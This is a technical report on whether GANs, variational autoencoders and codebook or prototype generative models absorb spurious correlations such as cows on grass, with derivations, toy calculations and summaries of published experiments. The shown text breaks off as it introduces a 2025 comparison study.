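# Whether generative models absorb spurious correlations from confounded training data

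## Confounded data and the kinds of generative model compared

A generative model is a computer program trained on a collection of examples to produce new examples of the same kind, such as pictures, speech or text. Training fits the program to the statistics of the collection, including accidental correlations. For example, if nearly every photograph of a cow shows grass, cows and grass are correlated in the data, even though grass isn't part of what makes an animal a cow. Whether the model learns this correlation matters when someone uses the model, or data it generated, in a setting where cows don't stand on grass.

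This report considers three families of generative model: generative adversarial networks (GANs), variational autoencoders with Gaussian latent variables, and models built on discrete codes or prototypes. Diffusion and autoregressive models are the current point of comparison. No published experiment appears to have trained all three families on one confounded dataset, so any ranking must rely on derivations and on experiments that used different data.

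### Cows, camels and the ground they stand on

Take a collection of photographs, half of cows and half of camels, in these proportions:

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 45% | 5% |
| Camel | 5% | 45% |

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes the thought experiment behind the table above. A neural network trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts lowers its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows, then fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns this into a numerical test with two settings, the share *s* of animals that are cows and the share *p* of animals that stand on their usual ground. Setting *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9 produces the table. The test also makes the background features a hundred times larger than the animal features, so a classifier that uses only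 the animal features needs very large weights.

The well-known story about cows and camels rests on only three photographs, which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* with the labels that a commercial tagging service gave them. The service gave "cow" a score of 99% for an animal in a pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of the two seaside pictures. In their measured experiment, which included no camels, they trained a classifier on animals photographed by fixed cameras in the American Southwest. Its error was 19.06% at the camera locations it had trained on and 41.04% at new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than double the error at familiar ones. The animal's surroundings are therefore only part of what changes between locations.

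### Confounder, spurious feature, shortcut

A confounder is a third factor that makes two features occur together though neither causes the other. In the example, it is the place where the pictures were taken. Suppose half the pictures come from a farming district where the ground is all grass and 90% of the animals are cows, and the other half come from a desert where the ground is all sand and 90% of the animals are camels. Combining the two halves gives exactly the table. The cows don't cause the grass, and within either place the ground is always the same, so it gives no information about the animal.

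Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, give a formal test for confounding that compares the observed data with what would happen under an intervention. In the collection, 90% of the cows stand on grass. If an experimenter chose the animal for each picture by tossing a coin, regardless of the ground, only 50% of the cows would stand on grass. The two figures differ, so animal and ground are confounded. In the causal graph they study, the amount of confounding is twice the mutual information between the two features, which is the number of bits of information one feature gives about the other. For the cow table, this is about 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 bits, on a scale from 0, where the ground gives no information about the animal, to 2, where it determines the animal.

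Selection bias can also produce such a table, even without a common cause. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the association between cows and pastures to whoever selected the pictures, because they chose ones of cows in pastures. The model receives the same proportions whether the association comes from selection or a common cause.

The shape of the animal is the core feature, which defines the label and stays predictive when conditions change. The ground is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data only because of how the data arose. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it did in the past. They imagine one country where 80% of cow pictures show green pasture and another where 90% do. The percentage differs between the countries but the shape of a cow does not, and their training method, invariant risk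 minimisation, uses that difference between environments to tell the two kinds of feature apart. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies the method to text, also distinguishes stable from environment-specific correlations, and stresses that the method depends on the spurious ones varying across the training environments.

Pooling the data, as in the table, hides that variation. A classifier can still use the labels, and one picture in ten contradicts the rule "grass means cow". A generative model trained without labels lacks even this evidence, because its training treats the animal and the ground alike, as features of the picture.

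"Grass means cow" is a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and fails when the correlation changes. The rule is right 90% of the time on new photographs from the same table. On out-of-distribution photographs, which come from a different distribution than the training data, it is right 50% of the time if animals and ground are matched at random, and 10% of the time if the table is reversed. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as rules that do well on familiar data and badly elsewhere.

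Their toy experiment also shows why it is useful to distinguish a spurious feature, which belongs to the data, from a shortcut, which belongs to a particular trained model. They made 4,000 training images in which stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left and moons only in the other two corners. A fully connected network scored 100% in training but 51.0%, about chance, once the shapes could appear anywhere. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, scored 100% on both. Both networks had the same training data and the same spurious feature (location), but only the fully connected network used location as a shortcut.

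In the table, cows on grass and camels on sand are the majority groups, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The other two cells are the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy in the cell where it does worst. The rule "grass means cow" has an average accuracy of 90% but a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

### How each family works

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN, which consists of two networks. The generator turns random noise into a picture, and the discriminator takes a picture and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Each round of training first draws a batch of generated pictures and a batch of real ones, and adjusts the discriminator to raise log D(x) on real pictures and log(1 − D(G(z))) on generated ones, where D is the discriminator, G the generator, x a real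 picture and z the noise. It then draws fresh noise and adjusts the generator to lower log(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training, this objective gives the generator only a weak signal, because the discriminator is nearly certain that the crude pictures are generated, so the generator can be trained to raise log D(G(z)) instead. A trained GAN produces samples but no explicit probability for a given picture. If the generator trains too much between updates of the discriminator, it may map many different noise values to the same output, and some kinds of example then disappear from its samples. Cows on sand would probably be among them. This failure is called mode dropping.

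A variational autoencoder also has two networks, an encoder and a decoder, which work together. *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic, 2018) describes the usual Gaussian form. The encoder takes a picture and outputs a mean and a variance for each of a few dozen or a few hundred internal variables, which make up the latent space. During training, a value for each variable is drawn from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from these values. The training loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) that grows as the encoder's distribution departs from a fixed prior, normally a standard normal distribution with independent coordinates. To let gradients pass through the random draw, training samples standard normal noise, multiplies it by the encoder's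 standard deviation and adds the mean. Generating a new picture uses only the decoder, which is given latent values drawn from the prior. "Gaussian variational model" here means a variational autoencoder with continuous latent variables and a normal prior.

The vector-quantised autoencoder replaces the continuous variables with a choice from a list. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) proposed a version in which the encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors, and the model rounds each vector to the nearest entry in a learned table, the codebook. For pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, the grid was 32 by 32 and the codebook had 512 entries. The decoder receives only the rounded vectors. Rounding has no gradient, so training copies the gradient at the decoder's input to the encoder's output. The loss has a reconstruction term, a term that moves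 codebook entries towards the encoder outputs, and a "commitment" term that keeps the encoder outputs close to their entries.

This training produces a compressor and treats every code as equally likely. Van den Oord and colleagues then trained a second model on the grids of codes to predict each code from those before it. Sampling uses this second model to produce a grid, then decodes it. Much of the system's information about which codes occur together is therefore in the second model, outside the codebook.

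A prototype is one of a finite set of learned vectors, each of which represents a group of similar inputs or parts of inputs. Codebook entries are prototypes in this sense. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the aim of codebook training as making each vector summarise a cluster of encoder outputs, and *Unsupervised acoustic unit discovery for speech synthesis using discrete latent-variable neural networks* (2019) calls the entries "prototype embedding vectors". The term "discrete prototype-based" also covers two other designs. Mixture or cluster models divide the latent space into components, ideally one per category. For example, Tschannen and colleagues mention a model of handwritten digits with one Gaussian component per digit, learned with the help of some labels. Other networks compare an input with learned prototypes of whole classes or of parts, such as a hoof or a hump, and decide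 by similarity. These networks are usually classifiers and need not generate anything, so studies of them provide evidence about decisions but little about generated samples.

Diffusion models learn to predict random noise added in varying amounts to training images. To generate an image, they start with pure noise and remove it over many steps. Autoregressive models split an example into a sequence of pieces, such as words, pixels or codes, and predict each piece from those before it. Large language models work this way, and so does the second stage of the vector-quantised autoencoder.

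### Three senses of "absorb"

Arjovsky and colleagues were writing about classifiers when they described machines "absorbing" all the correlations in their training data. For a generative model, "absorbing" can mean three things, each measured differently.

The model may reproduce the correlation in its samples. To check, an experimenter draws several thousand samples, marks the animal and the ground in each, and fills in the table again. If 90% of the generated cows stand on grass, the model has copied the link; if 97% do, it has strengthened the link, which is called bias amplification. Another classifier usually does the marking, and its errors affect the result. A classifier that mistakes the ground in 5% of pictures at random would turn a true 90% into a measured 86%. One that has itself learned to guess "grass" on seeing a cow would raise the figure. *Generative Interventions for Causal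 Learning* (2020) guards against the second error. It predicts nuisances, its term for background, viewpoint and the like, and then trains another network to guess the object's category from those predictions alone. That network did no better than random guessing. By this measure, nuisances and labels stayed correlated in data augmented with a GAN, but the correlation disappeared in data from the paper's own method, which intervenes on the nuisances.

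The model may encode the correlation in its latent space. One way to check is a latent traversal, which changes one latent variable, holds the others fixed, and decodes the result. In Tschannen and colleagues' example, a variational autoencoder with a strengthened penalty, trained on rendered 3D objects, had separate variables for object shape, wall colour, object height and object colour, while some of its other variables changed several things at once. If a single variable turned cow into camel and grass into sand together, that variable would encode the confounded correlation. The other way is to use a probe, a small classifier that predicts the animal or the ground from the latent values. On the cow table, a ground probe can score 90% using only information about the animal, so only its score on balanced pictures is informative.

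The third possibility is that a classifier's decisions rely on the correlation. A discriminative classifier is trained to predict the label directly from the input, which may come from a generative model's latent space. A generative classifier models the inputs for each label, then picks a label using Bayes' rule. Worst-group accuracy is the usual measure of this reliance for both.

A model can absorb the link in one of these senses and not in another. If a generative classifier has the table exactly right and reads animal shapes without error, its samples put 90% of cows on grass, so it has absorbed the link in the first sense. Shown a cow on sand, it compares the probability of that picture given "cow", which is 0.1, with the probability given "camel", which is zero because no camel has a cow's shape. It answers "cow", and its worst-group accuracy is 100%. Now suppose it reads shape correctly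 only 80% of the time, whatever the ground. Even when it reads the shape of a cow on sand correctly, it gives "cow" 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and "camel" 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so it wrongly answers "camel". With equal numbers of cows and camels, the answer becomes correct once the reading of shape is more than 90% reliable, because the ground is 90% reliable. The proportions in the samples could be the same in all these cases.

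A vector-quantised model might have separate codes for cow shapes and grass, while the second-stage model places them together in nine out of ten samples. The correlation would then be in the samples but not in the codes. Or a latent space might represent animal and ground in separate variables, and a classifier trained on it might use the ground variable because it is easier to fit. So we cannot infer what a classifier relies on from the model's samples, or the reverse.

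In 2020 there was some hope that generative training would reduce shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues traced shortcuts partly to discriminative training, which can stop at any feature good enough to separate the classes, and observed that learning to generate the data forces a network to model every variation in it. A network that generates images of cows has to model their shape, but also the grass and how often the two occur together. Geirhos and colleagues cautioned that modelling everything need not give representations that are useful for other tasks, let alone out-of-distribution generalisation. They looked instead to disentanglement, the search for latent variables that match the true factors behind the data. Confounding also hinders disentanglement. Reddy and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that spuriously correlated features are hard to disentangle by generative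 modelling, and that recovering the underlying factors is infeasible without extra supervision.

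## What each training objective rewards when the data are confounded

Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve one number, the training objective. In all three families, the objective depends on how closely the model matches the pictures in the collection, and it has no term that separates core features from spurious ones. In the collection of cows and camels, 90% of the animals stand on their usual ground. Given unlimited data and a network that can represent any distribution, the model that scores best produces the four combinations of animal and ground in exactly the proportions of the table. Real models fall short of this optimum, and the objectives differ in which errors they penalise most.

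### The shared optimum

Maximum likelihood training raises the average log-probability that a model gives to the training examples. With unlimited data, this average equals

−H(data) − KL(data ‖ model)

H(data) is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the data of log(p_data(x) / p_model(x)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best model is the data distribution. An autoregressive model can compute the log-probability of an example and train on that value directly.

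A variational autoencoder can't do this, because the probability of a picture involves every possible setting of the latent variables. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, train it on a quantity that never exceeds the log-probability, the evidence lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here z stands for the latent variables, q(z|x) for the encoder's distribution, p(z) for the prior and p(x|z) for the decoder. The average E is over values of z drawn from the encoder. The first term measures reconstruction, and the second is the penalty for departing from the prior. The bound falls short of the true log-probability by KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), the encoder's distance from the exact distribution of the latent variables given the picture. *Anomaly localization by modeling perceptual features* (2020) gives the average of the bound over the data as

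−H(data) − KL(data ‖ model) − average of KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

This is highest when the model matches the data and the encoder is exact.

A VAE's encoder and decoder are usually Gaussian. Dai and Wipf (2019) prove in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* that such a model can still come arbitrarily close to the data distribution if it has enough latent variables and flexible enough networks.

They also identify an exception. Realistic pictures fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. On such data the decoder's variance can shrink towards zero, which sends the model's density on the surface, and with it the objective, towards infinity. A model can reach this optimum with the wrong proportions of pictures, because the penalty for wrong proportions is finite and the gain from shrinking the variance is unlimited. The optimum therefore guarantees that the model has found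 the right surface, but not that 90% of its cows stand on grass. To learn the proportions, Dai and Wipf train a second, smaller variational autoencoder on the latent values of the first.

A GAN has no log-probability to raise. Its discriminator D raises, and its generator G lowers, a shared objective:

E_data[log D(x)] + E_noise[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

For a fixed generator, Goodfellow and colleagues show that the best discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_model(x)). Substituting this into the objective leaves the generator to minimise

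−log 4 + 2 × JSD(data, model)

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) as comparing the data and generator distributions with a shared intermediate one. That intermediate distribution is their average, and JSD is the mean of their Kullback–Leibler divergences from it. JSD is zero only when the generator reproduces the data distribution.

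The proof assumes that the generator can represent any distribution, but Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that a real generator can represent only a limited family. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) adds that the convergence results depend on convexity and do not apply when training updates the parameters of neural networks. Training may therefore never reach the optimum identified in the proof.

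The vector-quantised autoencoder of van den Oord and colleagues minimises

−log p(x|e) + ‖sg[z_e] − e‖² + β‖z_e − sg[e]‖²

where z_e is the encoder's output, e is the nearest codebook entry, and sg marks a quantity that training treats as a constant in that term. The three terms are the reconstruction error, the codebook loss and the commitment loss. They set the weight β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 made little difference.

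The Kullback–Leibler penalty is missing because it is constant. The encoder chooses one code with certainty and the prior gives all K codes equal probability, so the penalty is log K for every picture, as *Generative Models* derives. The first stage of training therefore has no term for how often each code should occur, and the second stage supplies one by fitting a distribution to the codes. If the codes lose no information about the pictures, the two stages together have the same optimum as the other families.

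### The cost of leaving the correlation out

Suppose a model generates cows and camels equally often, and grass and sand equally often, but pairs them at random. It gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, so its average log-probability is log 0.25 = −1.386 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) A model that matches the proportions in the training data averages 0.9 × log 0.45 + 0.1 × log 0.05 = −1.018 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats per picture, is the mutual information between animal and ground, and is the smallest possible shortfall for any model that treats the two as independent.

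Reddy and colleagues' measure of confounding is twice this figure, so a model loses more by leaving out stronger confounding. If only 60% of the animals stood on their usual ground, the loss would be 0.020 nats.

Learning the link between cows and grass gains a model 0.368 nats, or 0.53 bits, per picture. Over 100 pictures, this adds up to overwhelming evidence for the link, because the model with the right proportions gives the whole set a probability about 10¹⁶ times higher than the independent model does. But the gain is a tiny part of the training objective. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 3,072 colour values each, van den Oord and colleagues report 4.51 bits per value for a continuous variational autoencoder and 4.67 for their discrete one. That is about 13,900 and 14,300 bits per picture, a difference of nearly 500 bits. A model with limited capacity could gain far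 more by improving textures and edges than by learning the link, so it may not learn it even though the objective rewards it.

The objectives also differ in which errors they penalize heavily. The next table gives the loss, in nats above the optimum, for several ways of getting the proportions wrong while keeping cows and camels equally common. The GAN column assumes the best possible discriminator.

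| Proportions in the model | Likelihood | GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the data (10% of animals off their usual ground) | 0 | 0 |
| Minority groups halved (5%) | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| Minority groups absent (0%) | Infinite | 0.072 |
| Animal and ground independent (50%) | 0.368 | 0.203 |

Under maximum likelihood, a model that gives zero probability to anything in the data receives an infinite penalty, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The GAN objective's penalty for such omissions is finite, and removing every cow on sand and every camel on grass incurs about a third of the penalty for making animal and ground independent. Both objectives penalize a moderate exaggeration of the correlation only slightly. The table compares outcomes only, and a real training run may be unable to reach some of them.

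### Four small models of the cow table

We can see how limited models handle the table by reducing each picture to two numbers. The animal is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The correlation between the two numbers is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a model produces intermediate values, a positive animal number counts as a cow and a positive background number counts as grass. The results below are calculated from the cow table, not taken from a published experiment.

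| Model | Animals off their usual ground in the output | Correlation of the signs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 10% | 0.8 |
| Two prototypes | 0% | 1 |
| Four prototypes, drawn at training frequencies | 10% | 0.8 |
| Four prototypes, drawn uniformly | 50% | 0 |
| Gaussian, full samples | 20.5% | 0.59 |
| Gaussian with one latent variable, decoded means | 0% | 1 |
| GAN without minority groups | 0% | 1 |

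#### Two prototypes

If the encoder and decoder copy their input, the vector-quantisation objective reduces to placing prototypes to minimise the average squared distance from each picture to its nearest prototype. One solution with two prototypes splits the pictures by animal. The cow prototype is the average cow, with an animal value of 1 and a background value of 0.8, because 90% of cows have a background of +1 (grass) and 10% have −1 (sand). A cow on sand is closer to this prototype than to the camel one, so the model reconstructs it as a cow on a background close to grass. The squared error is 3.24 for a cow on sand and 0.04 for a cow on grass, with an average of 0.36.

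Splitting by background gives the same average error, and no other split does better, so the objective does not favor the core feature when both features have the same scale. If the scale of the background doubles, so that grass is +2 and sand is −2, splitting by animal gives an error of 1.44, while splitting by background still gives 0.36. The best prototypes therefore represent "grass" and "sand", with animal values of 0.8 and −0.8, and a cow on sand is reconstructed as a camel on sand. With a background a hundred times larger than the animal, as in the 2021 numerical test of cows and camels, the errors would be 3,600 and 0.36.

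The minority groups are lost only when there are fewer prototypes than combinations. The effect of scale is more general, because any squared-error objective gives more weight to features that change more pixel values. In a photograph, the ground often covers more pixels than the animal. A network can weaken this effect by rescaling features inside the encoder, but the reconstruction error is still computed over pixels.

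#### Four prototypes

With four prototypes, each combination of animal and background gets its own, so the model reconstructs every picture, including a cow on sand, with zero error. The correlation is now entirely in how often the model uses each code, 45% for each majority group and 5% for each minority group. Drawing the four codes with equal probability therefore removes it. A second-stage model fitted to the code frequencies restores it, and doing so reduces the average code length by 0.368 nats per picture, from log 4 = 1.386 to 1.018.

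The separation is this clean largely because the example is a toy. Real pictures vary within each combination, and a larger codebook tends to have more entries where pictures are common. With nine entries for each majority group and one for each minority group, uniform draws from the 20 codes would reproduce the original table. A real vector-quantised autoencoder also uses a whole grid of codes for each picture. Drawing every code in the grid uniformly would break the link between cows and grass, but it would also break the links between a cow's head and its body, and removing only the spurious link would require knowing which one it is.

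#### A fitted Gaussian

The simplest continuous model is a two-dimensional normal distribution with the same means, variances and correlation as the data. Because it spreads probability over values between the four corners, the signs disagree more often than in the data. With correlation r, they disagree in a proportion arccos(r)/π of samples, which is 20.5% for r = 0.8, compared with 10% in the data. The model therefore matches the correlation, but cows appear on sand about twice as often in its samples as in the data.

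A variational autoencoder with a linear decoder fits such a distribution. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) prove in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that it has the same optimum as probabilistic principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most and treats the rest as noise. In the cow table, the data have a variance of 1.8 along the line where animal and background are equal and 0.2 along the line where they are opposite. With one latent variable z, the decoder keeps only the first line and outputs a mean of 0.894 × z for both features, so no decoded mean represents a cow on sand.

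The decoder also has a noise variance, here 0.2. Adding this noise separately to each feature restores the variance of 1 and the correlation of 0.8, and 20.5% of the samples again have opposite signs. The same trained model can appear to erase the minority groups or to double them, depending on whether someone looks at decoded means or full samples. The difference can be hard to see in published work. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that most pictures from other deep generative models showed means, not samples. For photographs, the decoded mean is more informative, because noise added separately to each pixel makes the picture grainy but doesn't turn grass into sand.

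A second latent variable could represent the line along which animal and background disagree, but training may leave it unused. According to Lucas and colleagues, a linear model drops any direction whose variance is smaller than the decoder's noise variance, an instance of posterior collapse. Dai and Wipf note that practitioners commonly fix this noise variance at about 1. In the toy example, the variance along the line of disagreement is only 0.2, so the model discards the direction that distinguishes minority from majority pictures. Learning the noise variance along with the other parameters avoids the problem in the linear case. A heavier penalty for departing from the prior has the same effect as a larger noise variance, so the stronger penalties used for disentanglement are a risk to minority groups.

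A deep decoder can reproduce the table's proportions exactly. Given two independent standard normal variables, it can draw a cow when the first is above zero and a camel otherwise, and put the animal on its usual ground when the second is below 1.28, which happens 90% of the time. The figure of 20.5% therefore applies only to the linear model, but other models may also lose a direction with low variance. Lucas and colleagues found that their linear analysis also predicted the behaviour of deep variational autoencoders.

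#### A GAN that drops the minority groups

Suppose the generator makes only cows on grass and camels on sand, in equal numbers. The correlation in its samples is 1, up from 0.8 in the data. The best discriminator gives a cow on grass a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5) = 0.47 of being real, and a cow on sand a probability of 1, since every such picture comes from the training data.

The second figure, the discriminator's certainty about cows on sand, does not correct the generator as long as it makes no such pictures, because its loss averages only over pictures it has made. The generator receives only a weak signal that its cows on grass are slightly too common, a score of 0.47 instead of 0.5. In a real GAN, the discriminator's gradient might still move a picture of grass towards sand through intermediate pictures, which the four-cell toy model doesn't have.

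The calculation shows how a GAN can amplify a correlation with little penalty in the training objective, but not how often this happens. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the only optimum is the data distribution, so any amplification comes from the networks' limited capacity or from the course of training, and its size has to be measured.

### Why the data cannot mark a feature as spurious

Observational data alone do not show which correlations are accidental, so a model cannot learn from them to keep the shape of the cow but ignore its link with the grass. Two different programs could produce the table. One tosses a coin to choose the animal and then places it on its usual ground 90% of the time. The other tosses a coin to choose the ground and then adds the usual animal 90% of the time. With either program, 45% of pictures show cows on grass and 5% show cows on sand, so drawing more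 pictures would not distinguish them. They differ only under an intervention, such as fixing the ground as sand. The first program then still draws cows half the time, while the second draws them 10% of the time.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a related result about latent spaces. For any set of two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to transform them into new variables that have the same distribution but each depend on every old variable. A decoder that first undoes the transformation produces the same pictures from the new variables. A method that uses only the pictures can't distinguish the two models, and a representation that separates the factors of one mixes the factors of the other.

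Rotating two independent standard normal variables by 45 degrees produces two new variables that are also independent and standard normal, but each combines both originals. If one original variable controlled an animal's size and the other its position, changing either new variable would change both size and position.

More data wouldn't help. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the right answer as labelled data accumulate. The result concerns arbitrary data. Real pictures may have structure that leads some models to the separated solution, but researchers can't confirm that assumption from the pictures alone. When Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, the random seed and training settings mattered more than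 the choice of method, and they could not identify the well-separated models without labels for the factors.

The theorem assumes that the latent variables are independent, though it is expected to extend to dependent ones. Confounded data raise a further difficulty. If a model has an independent prior, with one latent variable that controls only the animal and another that controls only the ground, its samples must pair animals and ground at random, and it loses the 0.368 nats per picture calculated above. The deep decoder described earlier avoids this loss because its ground depends on both latent variables, the one that chooses the animal and the one that decides whether the ground is usual. With an independent prior, the objective therefore favours mixing the spurious feature with the core one. A model whose prior allows correlated variables could keep the features separate without this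 loss, but nothing in the objective would require it to.

Information from outside the pooled pictures can help distinguish between explanations that fit the pictures equally well. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes both ordinary and causal methods as a task, such as reconstruction, plus a constraint on the latent space. Ordinary constraints require closeness to a prior, sparsity or discrete codes, none of which refers to causes. Many causal methods add labels, the environment or time that each example comes from, or pairs of examples before and after an intervention. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, uses differences between environments. The label "cow" on its own is weaker evidence, because both shape and ground predict it.

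### Generative and discriminative classifiers at the optimum

A generative classifier gets the probability of a label for a picture x from Bayes' rule:

p(label | x) = p(x | label) × p(label) / p(x)

A discriminative classifier estimates p(label | x) directly. If it minimises the usual logarithmic loss with unlimited data and capacity, its optimum is the true p(label | x) in the training distribution. A generative classifier computes p(label | x) from p(x | label) and p(label) using Bayes' rule, so if it fits the training distribution perfectly, it gets the same result.

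The earlier generative classifier, which reads shape with 80% reliability, scored "cow" 0.08 and "camel" 0.18 for a cow on sand whose shape it read correctly. Its probability of "cow" is therefore 0.08 / 0.26 = 31%. A perfectly fitted discriminative classifier with the same information also gives 31%, so both answer "camel" and rely on the ground to the same extent. The 31% is correct for the training distribution, but it leads to errors where cows often stand on sand.

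The equality is guaranteed only for pictures that can occur in the training distribution. For those pictures, any difference between the two classifiers must come from finite data, limited capacity or a wrong model. The cow table includes all four combinations, so the equality applies to cows on sand. If every cow had stood on grass, p(x) would be zero for a cow on sand, and a perfect fit would not determine what either classifier should answer.

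The classic comparison is between naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the features as independent given the label, and logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. If the independence assumption holds, the two produce identical classifiers as the training set grows without limit, according to lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) showed that when the assumption fails, logistic regression has lower error given enough training data, but naive Bayes may approach its own, higher error much faster. Naive Bayes can therefore be more accurate on small training sets and less accurate on large ones, a pattern that broadly held in the paper's comparison on 15 datasets. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) obtained similar theoretical results under weaker assumptions.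 All these results concern error on new data from the training distribution, so they do not establish which classifier would do better if the distribution changed.

A classifier can rely even more on the background when its model of the data is wrong. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) identifies the limitation of naive Bayes as ignoring dependence between features. To see the effect in the cow table, suppose a classifier reads the shape with 95% reliability and receives the ground twice, from the left and right halves of the picture, which always match. For a cow on sand whose shape it reads correctly, the true odds of "cow" against "camel" are (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 2.1, or a probability of 68%. Naive Bayes treats the two halves as independent evidence and multiplies by 0.1 / 0.9 again, so the odds fall to 0.23, or 19%, and it classifies the cow as a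 camel. Logistic regression can split the ground's weight between the two copies and return the correct 68%.

A different modelling error has the opposite effect. If a generative classifier failed to learn the correlation, it would give sand the same probability for cows as for camels. The ground would then cancel out of Bayes' rule, and the classifier would give "cow" a probability of 95% based on the shape alone. It would classify cows on sand better, even though it would model the training pictures worse by the same 0.368 nats.

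## Experiments on what GANs, variational autoencoders and diffusion models generate

The training objectives barely penalise small errors in the proportions, so the only way to find out whether a model reproduces, amplifies or dilutes a correlation is to train it on data where the correlation is known and count the features in its samples. A model that dilutes the correlation might, for example, put a larger share of cows on sand than the data do.

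Most experiments of this kind use simple pictures, such as coloured circles or handwritten digits, whose features are easy to control and count. Many leave some combinations of these features out of the training data entirely. The confounding in the cow table is milder, because one cow in ten stands on sand.

### Copying a few combinations, mixing many

*Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2018) trained GANs and variational autoencoders on pictures with a controlled number, colour, size or location of objects, then measured the same features in the generated pictures. When one feature was controlled at a time, both kinds of model also generated values near those in the training data. After training on pictures that all contained six dots, the GAN generated pictures with four to nine. When every training circle was either 30% or 40% red, the most common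 generated circle was 35% red. When the two values were 30% and 90%, the model kept them distinct. The fitted Gaussian in the cow table also filled in values between those in its training data, but grass and sand are presumably more like 30% and 90% red than 30% and 40%.

To study combinations, they used circles with five sizes, nine horizontal positions, nine vertical positions and five proportions of red, which gives 2,025 possibilities. They trained only on a random selection of between 10 and 400 of these. A second dataset showed three handwritten digits side by side, and they used between 10 and 160 of its 1,000 possible numbers. They calculated recall, the share of training combinations that the model also generated, and precision, the share of generated combinations that were in the training data.

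Recall was very high for both families, while precision depended on how many combinations the training data contained. With 10 to 20 combinations, the models copied them almost exactly. With about 80 to 100, they also generated many new ones. Increasing the network from 3 million to 24 million parameters made almost no difference, nor did halving or doubling the number of training pictures.

A third dataset, of pictures that each show two computer-drawn solids, is closer to the cow table because one shape is tied to one colour. The small version had four pairs of shapes and four pairs of colours, which mixed freely except that a torus with a cone always appeared as a blue torus and a red cone. The GAN generated 24 pictures of a torus with a cone, and 19 of them had the training colours. In the larger version, with nine pairs of shapes and nine of colours, a cone with a cylinder had only two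 of the colour pairs in training. Of the 37 generated pictures of that pair of shapes, 26 had one of the other seven colour pairs. The GAN mostly kept the link between shape and colour in the small version and nearly lost it in the large one.

In both versions, the restricted pair, the torus with the cone, kept roughly its original frequency. In the small version, each of the other three shape pairs had between 94 and 99 pictures, about four times as many as the restricted pair, which is the same ratio as in the training data. A model can thus get the frequency of each feature right while changing how the features combine.

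The cow table has only four combinations, so it would be among the cases that the models copy. But real photographs of cows also differ in breed, pose, weather and much else, and it is unclear whether a model trained on them would behave as models do with few combinations or with many.

The experiment provides limited evidence about minority groups, for two reasons. All the chosen combinations of circles or digits were equally common, so none was a minority. Zhao and colleagues also counted a combination as generated if the model produced it at least a tenth as often as it appeared in the training data. A model that made cows on sand only a tenth as often as it should would still have perfect recall, so the result rules out the complete loss of a group but not a severe drop in how often the model generates it.

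The GANs and the variational autoencoders behaved similarly, with both convolutional and fully connected networks. Likelihood training penalises a model far more heavily for dropping minority groups than the original GAN objective does. If such differences in objective determined what a trained model generates, the two families should have produced clearly different combinations. Zhao and colleagues left open what causes the shared pattern.

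However, they had chosen a GAN that covers its training data well, a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, which replaces the logarithmic objective with another measure of distance between distributions. They chose it because DCGANs, an earlier convolutional design, suffered from "severe mode missing" and were unsuitable for the experiments. They gave no figures for this and did not report which kinds of picture the DCGANs dropped. The kind matters because mode dropping strengthens a correlation when the missing pictures come from the minority groups.

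### A feature confined to one class

*Do generative models learn rare generative factors?* (2025), from the University of Edinburgh, comes closest to a side-by-side comparison of model families. It trains a plain GAN, a standard variational autoencoder and a simple diffusion model on the same confounded data. It leaves vector-quantised models, which this report also considers, to future work.

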